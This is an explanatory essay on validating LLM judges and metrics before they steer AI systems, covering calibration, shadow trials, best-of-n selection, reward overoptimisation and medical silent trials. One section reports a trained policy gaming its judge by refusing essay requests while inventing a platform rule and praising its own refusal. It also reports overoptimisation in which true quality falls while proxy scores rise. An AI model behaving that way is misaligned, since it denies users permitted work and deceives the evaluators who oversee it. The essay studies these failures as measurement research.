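# How a metric can earn the authority to steer an AI system when there is no ground truth to check it against

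## Observing, calibrating and steering

A metric is any rule or model that scores an AI system's output or behaviour. The share of unit tests that a program passes is a metric. So is a language model that grades essays, and engineers call a model in that role a judge. People often use these scores to change the system's behaviour, which is called steering. For example, they can use scores to hold back a message, pick one of four drafts, or train the system to score higher. A mistake in the metric then becomes a mistake in what the system does.

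Before letting a metric steer a system, cautious teams run it in observe-only mode, also known as shadow or silent mode, in which they log its scores on real cases but don't act on them. They usually end this period once the scores agree well enough with something people already trust. That rule is sensible for an established task, but a new task may offer nothing to compare the scores with, and the metric can then stay in observe-only mode indefinitely.

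Suppose a research institute runs an agent that reads new papers in a very young field and writes two hundred one-page summaries a week for the staff. A judge gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the summary is sound. Nobody has graded summaries in this field before. The institute wants the judge to hold back the bad ones. What would the institute need to know before allowing that?

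Calibrating a metric would need a reference, meaning a measurement that people trust more than the metric and can check it against. If the metric is meant to detect summaries that misrepresent a paper, two specialists who read the paper closely could supply the reference. Their verdict on a single summary is a hand label. The ground truth is whether the summary does misrepresent the paper, and because specialists make mistakes, a reference may only come close to it.

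Checking the judge against the specialists is calibration. The JCGM, the committee responsible for the international vocabulary of metrology, defines calibration as an operation that first relates an instrument's indications to the values that measurement standards provide, then uses that relation to get a measurement result from an indication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes readings, which are states of the instrument, from outcomes, which are claims about the object. The judge's 0.8 is a reading. If the specialists pass only 30 of the 50 summaries that received 0.8, the institute should take 0.8 to mean a 60% chance that the specialists would pass the summary. Without the specialists, the institute could not establish this relation or turn the reading into an outcome.

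### What "is the judge any good?" can mean

The question combines three tests that a judge can pass or fail separately: whether it ranks cases correctly, whether its scores are calibrated, and whether it measures the intended thing at all.

Ranking depends only on the order of the scores. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good case scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raising every score to the tenth power turns 0.8 into 0.11 but leaves the AUROC unchanged. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of signals inside judge models, reports no calibration figure because its scores are not probabilities, and all its results would stay the same under any strictly increasing rescaling of them.

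Numbers that mean what they say satisfy a stricter condition. As Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, put it, about 80% of the responses scored 0.8 should be correct. The usual summary of the shortfall is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts cases into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct cases, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

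ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share correct in bin − average score in bin|

ECE does not measure whether a judge can separate sound summaries from unsound ones. If 60% of the summaries are sound and the judge returns 0.6 for every one, its ECE is zero even though its scores are all the same. It is also common for a model to rank answers fairly well but be poorly calibrated. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. Its ranking of answers was moderately good (AUROC 0.708), but its raw output predicted a 0.90 chance of correctness where the true rate was 0.47.

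Calibrating a judge's scores does little to improve its rankings. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) compared 17 ways of calibrating judges and found that 14 reduced error significantly, but the median rank correlation with human judgments stayed at 0.494. A good ranking doesn't guarantee accurate scores either. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge ordered versions of program code much as a human rater did (correlation 0.77) but reported a gap between them 2.8 times as large as the rater's. That comparison rests on one rater and 20 pairs, and either the judge or the rater could be wrong. Still, an institute that looked only at the correlation could badly overestimate how much a new version of its agent had improved.

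It is harder to establish whether the judge measures the intended quality, because agreement with labels is not enough to show that it does. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on edited text. They held steady when an edit left the quality unchanged (0.945 on a scale to 1), but their responsiveness was only 0.319 when an edit made a minimal change to it. The paper also found that models reading only the surface form of the text could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. So a judge may match the labels quite often for reasons unrelated to the quality being labelled.

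Sometimes the problem is the question people ask the judge. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study meant to count the falsehoods that AI agents asserted. Its judge counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report that a teammate had made an error. Better judges did not help, since labels from three capable models reproduced the problem under the original scoring. The extra counts fell more heavily on one side of the experiment, so they biased the comparison, whereas random errors would only have added noise. The institute could easily make the same mistake if it used a judge that looks for claims the paper contradicts, because that judge would mark down a summary that correctly explains that the paper refutes an earlier result.

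### Ways to steer, and what an error costs

The mildest form of steering is an alert that sends low-scoring summaries to a specialist. A false alarm wastes some of her time, and a miss mostly leaves the institute where it would have been without the metric. But her time is limited, and a metric that ranks cases well can still direct her to the wrong ones. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) describes a monitor that separated policy violations from acceptable cases perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but allocated a fixed budget of interventions poorly, because it ignored how much harm each violation would do. Erramilli concludes that a score is adequate or inadequate only for the particular action it directs.

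When the metric blocks summaries automatically, a specialist no longer reviews them. A sound summary with a low score is blocked, and probably nobody finds out. A bad one with a high score does more damage than before, since readers assume that the filter has caught the worst. The results also depend on the cut-off, so the scores must be calibrated. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that judges built on models of the GPT-4.1 class consistently passed agents that had failed, mostly at the point where an agent commits a change to a database. Even the strongest judge missed more than half of these failures when it lacked the policy document. The paper therefore advises against deciding a release on an unvalidated judge score alone.

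If the agent writes four drafts and the judge picks one, the metric shapes every summary that goes out, good weeks and bad. What counts here is the ranking of drafts of the same summary, and an overall correlation can hide how poor that is. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the effect on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. The judge's scores correlated 0.47 with the reference scores, a figure that many teams would accept. Landesberg then computed how much of the possible gain the judge's choices captured:

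recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) ÷ (quality of best picks − quality of random picks)

Recovery was 21%. Most of the variation in the scores, 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference, was between prompts, because some prompts get better answers than others, whoever writes them. The judge's scores reflected those differences, but among answers to the same prompt the correlation fell to 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 distinct values, so two thirds of the pairs tied. In Landesberg's example of the effect of ties, four candidates have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that ties them all leaves the choice to chance, so the expected quality is about 0.74 and there is no benefit from having four drafts. In a separate test with two candidates, asking the same judge directly which was better raised recovery from 21% to 61%, so part of the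 problem was how people had asked for the score.

The most consequential form of steering uses the score as a training reward. The metric then becomes the objective, and training builds its errors into the agent, where they remain after someone switches the metric off. Training also pushes the agent towards whatever the metric overrates, which can lead to overoptimisation, the stage at which higher scores no longer bring better work. An engineer can lift a mistaken block in a minute, but once someone notices bad training, undoing it may mean going back to an earlier version of the model.

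A description of a metric as "calibrated" is incomplete unless it says what the metric is for. Evidence that supports using a metric for alerts may give very little support for using it to choose between drafts. Permission to steer with a metric should likewise come with a scope, limits and conditions for withdrawal.

### What an observe-only log leaves out

*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook on systems that learn from the consequences of their actions, includes a short program for this kind of trial. A production controller routes traffic on a computer network, while a newly trained policy (the rule or model that chooses actions) runs beside it without affecting the network. For each event in the production log, the program works out what the new policy would have done and checks whether that action is safe. It then stores the time, the action taken, the action proposed,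 the safety verdict with its reason, and a field named "kpis_after_prod_action", which holds the network's performance figures after the production controller's action. The program cannot record performance after the proposed action, because the network carried out only the production controller's action.

A table in *FSPO* (2026), a paper on controlling the later training of language models within a budget, shows the gap. *FSPO* replays 150 logged intervals to four policies, and the results differ only in what each policy recommended. All four have the same 70,003 tokens and 973.503 seconds of processor time, because those figures come from the run that produced the log.

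How serious this problem is depends on the form of steering. If the institute currently sends out every summary, its log includes the ones the judge would have blocked, and later complaints could show whether blocking them would have been right. The log is much less useful if the judge is to choose among drafts, because the staff may have received the first draft when the judge scored the third highest, and nobody has read the third. The log is almost useless for training, since the agent that training would produce does not exist yet.

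Bista fills the gap with a prediction. A cost model Ĉ estimates what each action would cost in the current state s, and the difference serves as a risk score:

Δ = Ĉ(s, proposed action) − Ĉ(s, production action)

A positive Δ marks the new policy as riskier, and the textbook advises continuing the shadow trial until the score is stable across traffic conditions and failures. Stability seems too weak a test, because a cost model that always underestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions will give a stable but wrong Δ. The book calls for a "calibrated cost predictor", but the log can only be used to check that predictor on actions the production controller took, and the proposals that most need checking are the ones it never took. A later program in the same book stores the two predicted costs but no measured outcome.

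There is a statistical remedy when the production system varies its own behaviour. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), production systems record the probability of each action they log and correct for it when they learn. If the controller uses link B one time in ten, each observed result of using B counts ten times. The correction fails for actions with zero probability, and a controller that follows fixed rules gives many actions zero probability. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) avoids this problem by intervening during what it calls shadow mode. It compares each predicted gain with the gain that followed, and promotes its controller only after all nine available actions have occurred at least once and the predictions have beaten chance for long enough. This procedure is reasonable, but it is no longer observe-only, because it gets the missing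 outcomes by changing what the system does.

### The circle

The institute doesn't know how the drafts it never sent would have turned out, and nobody has recorded whether the summaries it did send were sound. This leaves it stuck, because a metric must be calibrated before it can have the authority to steer, calibration requires a reference, and a novel task has none. Waiting won't help, since after a year the log will hold more than 10,000 scores but no verdicts on the summaries. The institute can use the log to work out how often the judge fails to return a score, or how many summaries a given cut-off would hold back, but not whether the scores are right.

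Writing a marking scheme on the first day solves only part of the problem, because in a new field people partly work out the standard while they apply it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes "criteria drift", in which people's criteria for grading a language model's outputs depend on the outputs they have seen, so a change of model or prompt can require them to grade again.

Early thermometry faced the same problem. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns that were far too hot for ordinary thermometers by how much clay pieces shrank, and his critics proposed other methods. Hasok Chang, quoted in NYU lecture notes on his history of thermometry, judged that each rival standard was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that the rivals' main strength was "their agreement with each other".

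The institute has five ways to look for a substitute. It can pay specialists to label a separate sample as a reference, as *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) does with its independent calibration observations, though any wider claim then depends on whether the labelling procedure is valid. It can build cases whose correct score it knows in advance. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), for example, requires an agent that does nothing to score 0 and a reference solution to score 1. It can infer quality from agreement between different judges, much as psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, test whether different procedures for measuring one attribute give consistent results. It can reuse a calibration from a neighbouring task, but the calibration may not transfer well. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that a judge built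 by their own company had a calibration error of 0.048 on the mathematics answers used to fit the correction and 0.142 on program code. Or it can let the judge steer a small and reversible share of the work and learn from the results, as in the limited "canary" deployment that Bista places between shadow mode and full operation.

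## Judges used as training rewards: what optimisation does to a metric

Suppose the institute finds the money for its two specialists, and over a few months of observe-only running the judge agrees with them on nine summaries out of ten. That agreement may not hold once the agent is trained on the judge's scores. The specialists read summaries written by the present agent, and the kinds that the judge overrates may be so rare among them that they hardly lower the agreement rate. Training would reward the agent for writing those kinds of summary, which would make them more common.

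To see how much this matters, researchers have to measure true quality throughout training, which is expensive with human graders, so they use a large model as a substitute for the truth. This "gold" judge labels the examples used to train a smaller judge. The smaller judge then trains the policy, while the gold judge scores the policy along the way. The experiment works even if the gold judge is a poor measure of quality, because the smaller judge was trained to imitate it, and the gap between their scores shows what optimisation does to an imitation.

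### The gold score rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this design with models of the GPT-3 generation. Their gold judge was a reward model (a language model adapted to output a single score) with 6 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers, had the gold model pick the better one in each, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices. They then optimised answers for a small model's score, either through best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n answers and the small model picks one, or through reinforcement learning, where the small model's score is used to train the policy.

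Both methods raised the gold score at first and then lowered it, while the small model's score went on climbing. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's outputs have moved from the old policy's. Two simple curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

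Here α describes how fast real quality improves at the start, and β how fast the small model's errors offset that improvement. In the best-of-n curve, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at d = α/β, twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve from data with n up to 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. Larger reward models and more labels both gave better results. But with fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, which is a problem for a small institute that can't collect many labels.

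Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If a metric equals true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, then selecting high scores selects partly for quality and partly for luck:

expected gain in quality = metric gain × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

With equal variances, the true gain is half the apparent gain, but it is never negative. The gold score can fall only if optimisation leads the policy into regions where higher judge scores go with worse answers. The same pattern appeared in medicine in the CAST trial, where drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths.

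A common precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at any given distance from that point, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Removing a known flaw from the metric may not be enough either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Such training tends to exploit answer length, but correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

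A team that knows only how many labels it has can't yet look up a safe point to stop training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels but did not identify an explicit law for the effect.

### A judge that reasons

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether better judges would solve the problem, using gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they used those scores to train Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Some of these judges gave a score straight away. Others reasoned first, and most of those had also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning.

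The judges' scores then served as rewards for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, eight in this case, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge before training (100 is perfect, 0 is chance) and how the policies' gold scores changed.

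| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold score in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, given marking schemes written by the gold judge | 89.7 | rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning, not taught from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning, taught from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | keeps rising |
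| 8B, reasoning, taught from the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | keeps rising |

The agreement figures in the middle column did not predict the results in the last column. The judge with the highest agreement failed, and the two 4B judges had opposite results even though their agreement differed by less than a point. An institute that promoted its judge on an agreement figure would be relying on a number that, in this experiment, did not separate working judges from failing ones.

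Liu and colleagues then read the successful policies' outputs. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits worth changing, the Llama policy refused, citing a platform rule. It printed a line that seemed to end the answer, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a rule that forbade exactly this kind of essay. The gold judge treated the rule as genuine and gave the refusal 9 out of 9. Liu and colleagues found the same trick throughout the roughly one hundred outputs they inspected. They had already put defences against such tricks into the judge's instructions, and further changes aimed at this one also failed.

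The trick also worked on a different judge. The Llama policy, an 8-billion-parameter model that refuses to write essays, beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. This put it near the top of the ranking, above Gemini 2.5. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not do as well there, so training does not always produce such an effective trick.

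This undermines the gold-judge design. The gold score gave a warning by falling when the weaker judges failed, but it rose when the reasoning judges appeared to succeed, because the policy had found outputs that both they and the gold judge overrated. These judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, so they had probably also learned its blind spots. The problem was harder to catch because the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before it rose sharply. A 500-step trial would have shown nothing unusual, and people discovered the trick only by reading the outputs.

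### Does the more accurate judge train the better policy?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, asked this about medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a weighted list of criteria. The judge decided whether an answer met each one, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Zhang and colleagues trained two small policies (Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B) under two judges (Qwen2.5-3B and the stronger gpt-oss-20b), again with GRPO. In one comparison, they changed only the form of the verdict, using either a true/false judgment or a rating from 0 to 10. They measured the judges' accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models and used gpt-oss-120b to grade the trained policies.

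With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, yet they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. With the weaker judge, ratings were more accurate in three settings but produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons.

This happens because GRPO compares the scores of answers to the same prompt. A judge that overrates every answer by 0.2 therefore trains the policy exactly as an accurate judge would. If all eight answers get the same score, however accurate, the scores provide no training signal. True-or-false verdicts produce many ties. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a group in which six answers receive 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0, so 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. Ratings reduced ties in all eight settings. Ties had also made Landesberg's judge worse at choosing between drafts.

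The differences were small. The largest gain from ratings under gpt-oss-20b was from 0.557 to 0.589, and several others were within the variation between repeated runs. Another concern is that gpt-oss-120b both graded the policies and supplied one of the three votes on accuracy, since Liu and colleagues had shown that training can exploit that model. Accuracy also still mattered. When Zhang and colleagues varied the order of the judge's output, giving the verdict before the explanation produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings and the highest accuracy in five of eight. Testing a judge on answers to the same prompt, as Landesberg did, makes sense because those are the answers the judge will compare in GRPO.

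Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, give another reason to split a judgement into criteria. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, they partly cancel, and the variance of the noise in the total shrinks by a factor of

effective number of criteria = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

Averaging eight equally weighted criteria cuts the variance to an eighth, while four criteria weighted 4, 2, 1 and 1 reduce it only as much as 2.9 equal ones would. Bhattarai and colleagues add that errors the criteria share do not average away. Training exploits these shared errors. If the judge gives higher scores for a confident tone, it will do so on all eight criteria, and the policy will earn the bonus on each. For the same reason, a model's habitual errors survive when a team rewards it for matching the majority of its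 own answers.

Their own set-up has two features worth copying. The judge reads the source passage, which the policy never sees, so it can check claims against the passage instead of guessing from the style. They also tested the trained policy on four outside benchmarks with answer keys, including the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH, so those results don't depend on the judge's scores. The trained policy beat the original model on all four.

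### What a correlation guarantees

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) puts a limit on the damage that optimising a metric can do. They assume that people choose a metric because it correlates with what they want in the behaviour they have already seen. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a metric earns lower true reward than the old policy did.

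Let X be the metric and Y the true quality, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the old policy, and let r be their correlation there. For each possible case, let w be how many times as often the new policy produces it as the old one does. Under the old policy, w has mean 1, and its variance, called χ² (chi-squared), measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one.

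First, split true quality into the part that the metric tracks and a remainder Z that it misses:

Y = rX + √(1 − r²) Z

Z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with X. Moving to the new policy changes the average of any quantity by its covariance with w, so

true gain = r × metric gain + √(1 − r²) × covariance of w and Z

A covariance can't be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), which here is √χ² × 1. In the worst case it is fully negative, and therefore

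true gain ≥ r × metric gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)

The theorem in *Correlated Proxies* has a slightly different form. It follows from splitting the metric instead of the true quality:

true gain ≥ (metric gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) ÷ r

Both inequalities hold, so one may use whichever gives the higher guarantee. For r = 0.9 and a metric gain of one standard deviation, they give:

| χ² | Guaranteed true gain, first form | Guaranteed true gain, form in *Correlated Proxies* |
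|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 9 | −0.41 | −0.34 |

Most teams would be happy with a correlation of r = 0.9, but even then the guarantee stops holding somewhere between χ² = 4 and χ² = 6. With r = 0.8 and the same metric gain, it stops holding before χ² = 3.

For best-of-n selection, χ² equals (n − 1)² ÷ (2n − 1) when scores never tie, so choosing among the institute's four drafts gives about 1.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of four is about 1.03 standard deviations above average on the metric. At r = 0.9, the second form guarantees a true gain of at least 0.59. At r = 0.27, the correlation Landesberg found among answers to the same prompt, it guarantees no gain. Landesberg's judge still captured 21% of the possible gain. The bound describes a worst case, which would occur only if the new policy moved precisely towards the cases where the missing part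 of quality is lowest.

The bound requires that the new policy do nothing the old one never did, because the old correlation contains no information about such cases and χ² becomes infinite. It also requires a reference to estimate r, although the institute could estimate the metric gain and χ² from unlabelled outputs. The guarantee therefore covers only quality as the specialists see it.

Laidlaw and colleagues also show how badly training can go wrong when nothing limits how far the policy can move from normal driving. In a traffic simulator, they rewarded self-driving cars for the average speed of all vehicles, which correlates with short journeys in normal driving. The trained cars blocked the motorway's entrance ramps, so traffic already on the motorway flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. True reward, based on total commuting time, fell from −2,280 under normal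 driving to −57,380. When training included a χ² penalty for departing from normal driving, true reward rose to −1,150, not far from the −930 achieved by training on the true reward itself.

The penalty's effect depends on how it measures the distance between policies. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose actions close to the old policy's, but the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The penalty worked better when it compared the situations the policies reached as well as the actions they took. These results are encouraging, but the reported figures use the best penalty strength for each method, and identifying that strength requires the true reward.

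### Good forecasts and bad advice

A planner can also find a metric's errors without training, by comparing options and recommending the one with the highest predicted value. *Pitwall* (Santillana, 2026) describes a system that forecasts Formula 1 races and advises on when to change tyres. The system simulates 2,000 continuations of the race at a time. Santillana measured its forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0), where lower is better. The best configuration scored 0.0745 on the 2025 and 2026 seasons, which played no part in fitting the system.

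That configuration gave poor advice. It estimated the speed of each tyre type from laps in the race, but drivers tend to use soft tyres early, when the car is heavy with fuel, and hard tyres late, when it is light. So in 18 of the 24 races of 2025, the soft tyre did not come out as the fastest. This didn't harm the forecasts, because the distorted estimates also contained real information about how that race was going. But the planner used them as the tyres' true speeds and kept recommending a stop for a tyre that only looked fast. On lap 46 of the 2025 Spanish Grand Prix, it gave an immediate stop a 72.9% chance of success. After Santillana forced the tyre speeds into a plausible order, the figure was 23.4% and the advice changed to staying out. Yet the same correction made the forecasts worse, raising the Brier score to 0.0784 even after a full recalibration.

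A forecast predicts what will happen if people behave as they usually do, while advice depends on what would happen if they did something else. Santillana therefore runs separate configurations for probabilities and recommendations, and adds a component to either one only if it passes that configuration's own test.

The 2026 British Grand Prix produced a more extreme case. The system took its tyre estimates from the previous year's wet race, and they wrongly showed medium tyres as 14 seconds a lap faster than hard ones. The system then gave a car in 21st place, more than a minute behind the leader, an 89.1% chance of winning, but only under plans that switched it to medium tyres. Under every other plan, its chance was about zero. The search for the best plan had selected the plans that benefited from the error. With estimates from a dry race, the car's estimated chance of winning fell to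 0.0%.

There is stronger evidence that the original advice was bad than that the corrected advice is good. In 90.5% of 42 dry races, the original planner recommended running a set of tyres for longer than any car had managed. Limits drawn from seasons up to 2023 reduced this to 50.0%. The deployed version reached zero, but it uses each circuit's full history, so that figure is not a clean test. Agreement with the number of stops teams usually made rose from 59.5% to 69.0%, but teams make mistakes too, and no one knows how those races would have ended with a different number of stops.

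### Can a reward stay calibrated while the policy changes?

Agnihotri and Kapoor offer a more hopeful view. They argue that many rewards fail because their numbers were never probabilities in the first place, and that a calibrated reward can stay reliable during training. Their judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, gives the probability that the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, without seeing the answer key. It answers the question twice, with the options in opposite orders, to cancel any preference for the first one. A correction with two fitted numbers then adjusts the average:

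corrected log-odds = 1.036 × raw log-odds − 0.556

The correction lowers a raw score of 0.80 to 0.71, for example. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the correction on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and kept it fixed throughout training.

They used the result to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO for 100 steps. Its accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Using the answer key as the reward gave 76.9%, and a random reward gave 72.8%, so training alone did not produce the improvement. They also used the answer key to check the reward on all 25,600 answers the policy wrote during training. The reward's calibration error was 0.074, and its average stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, with no sign that the policy learned to inflate its score.

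Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained a second policy for 50 steps on harder problems, 1,758 that the original mostly failed, this time with some credit for partial progress. Accuracy on MATH500 reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when training with the answer key, a difference within the noise. But the judge now overestimated how often answers were correct, giving them an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% were.

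A change in the base rate could account for much of this. The correction was fitted to a set of answers of which about 36% were right. Evidence that justifies a probability of 0.50 at that base rate justifies only about 0.27 when 17% of answers are right, even if the judge is just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training changes how often a policy is right, so it can make a calibration inaccurate even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit the judge.

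The successful run is also a fairly easy test. It lasted 100 steps, whereas the trick in Liu and colleagues' experiment took 700 or more to work, and the judge was about fifteen times the size of the policy. It used one random seed, one subject and a judge made by Agnihotri and Kapoor's own company. The run also doesn't show that a better-calibrated judge trains a better policy. A second judge on the same underlying model had nearly twice the calibration error (0.141), and its policy reached 75.5%. The 95% interval for the difference between the two policies runs from −0.5 to +3.1 points. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding, since GRPO depends on the order of the scores within a group of answers, and calibration mostly concerns the level of those scores.

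The harder problem for a novel task is that it has no answer key, and Agnihotri and Kapoor needed one to discover that 0.28 should have been 0.17. They suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled hard answers. They have not tried this on the hard mathematics problems, but on program code, refitting with 100 labels reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. The institute could do something similar by asking its specialists to label a fresh sample of summaries after each stage of training, instead of relying on labels from the old agent's work. A hundred labels would be enough to detect an overstatement of 11 percentage points, like the one Agnihotri and Kapoor found, because the standard error is just under 4 points when 17% of answers are correct.

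## Medicine: silent trials and stand-in outcomes

A hospital testing a predictive model has an advantage over the institute because, if it waits, it usually learns what happened to the patient, even if nobody has graded the prediction. Medicine also has decades of experience with the next step, basing decisions on a measure. Drug regulators sometimes approve a treatment for its effect on a scan or a blood test before anyone knows whether patients live longer.

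### A silent trial of kidney scans

Some babies have a swollen kidney because urine drains from it poorly, a condition called hydronephrosis. It often clears up without treatment, but some children need surgery. Doctors usually follow them with ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, and may add an unpleasant test with a catheter and a radioactive tracer. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model developed at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children to predict from the ultrasound images which kidneys are obstructed, meaning that the child will eventually need an operation.

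From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on scans from real clinic visits. The doctors treated the children as usual without seeing the predictions, and the team later looked up which children had gone to surgery. In medicine, this is called a silent trial. The table gives the results for the image-only version of the model. Sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flagged, and specificity is the share of the others that it left unflagged. Kwong and colleagues had set the cut-off in advance, aiming for 90% sensitivity.

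| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, 523 scans | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, after a fix to the image files | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, 711 new scans, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney, mainly because the file format had changed. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs before the model read them restored most of its performance. The new patients were also younger (35 weeks on average, against 61), and more of the obstructions were on the right side. Both differences were plausible explanations, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

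The team could have noticed the collapse without knowing any outcomes, because a model that flags every kidney is obviously broken. But to measure how well the fix worked, they had to know which kidneys needed surgery. The fix restored the ranking but left the cut-off in the wrong place, so the model still flagged about three quarters of the kidneys that did not need surgery. The team also needed the second silent trial, because they had used the first to find the fault and then retrain the model.

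The final figures are decent evidence for sparing low-scoring children the catheter, but weak evidence for sending high-scoring children to surgery sooner. In the second trial, 75 of the 711 scans showed obstructed kidneys. At 99% sensitivity and 52% specificity, the model would flag about 74 of those and about 305 of the rest, so only one in five flagged scans would come from a kidney that needed surgery. Of the roughly 330 unflagged scans, about one would show an obstructed kidney.

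The evidence is also weaker than 711 independent cases would provide, because the 711 scans came from 202 patients and Kwong and colleagues treated repeated scans of the same child as separate cases. They report 100% sensitivity for girls, but based on only six scans. They also acknowledge that surgery is an imperfect reference for obstruction, because the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement, the family's wishes and the guidelines at the time.

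### When the outcome arrives by itself

Models commonly do worse in silent trials than on old data, though rarely by as much as this one. In *DEPLOYR*, 12 models that predicted laboratory results at one health system generally had AUROCs several percentage points lower in silent use than in retrospective tests. *From prediction to practice* reports a 13-month silent test of a model that predicted which patients would miss an MRI appointment. The model's AUROC was 0.61 on 5,882 new appointments, down from 0.65 before the test. The model had relied most on the recorded reason for the appointment, and the entry "None Given" had become less than half as common since the early years of the training data.

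Hospitals that skip a local check can end up relying on a model that performs poorly. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model when an outside team tested it at a large academic centre. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays.

Observing the outcome works in these cases because someone would have recorded it anyway, such as whether a patient turned up for a scan. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a children's hospital that silently predicted the length of 1,052 stays. To check each prediction, the hospital only had to wait for the child to go home, and nobody had to judge whether the prediction was reasonable. The staff never saw the predictions, so these couldn't influence the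 discharge dates.

The same procedure is harder when the task is to read text. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues tested a system of language models that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy and grades their severity (*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, 2026). They measured detection with F1, a score that combines the share of the system's detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds, where 1 is perfect. The F1 for detecting current side effects was 0.92 on 263 old notes and 0.72 on 884 new notes during three months of silent running. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the second also covers judgements about the cause and the doctor's certainty. The system's severity grades matched human review on 62% of the notes.

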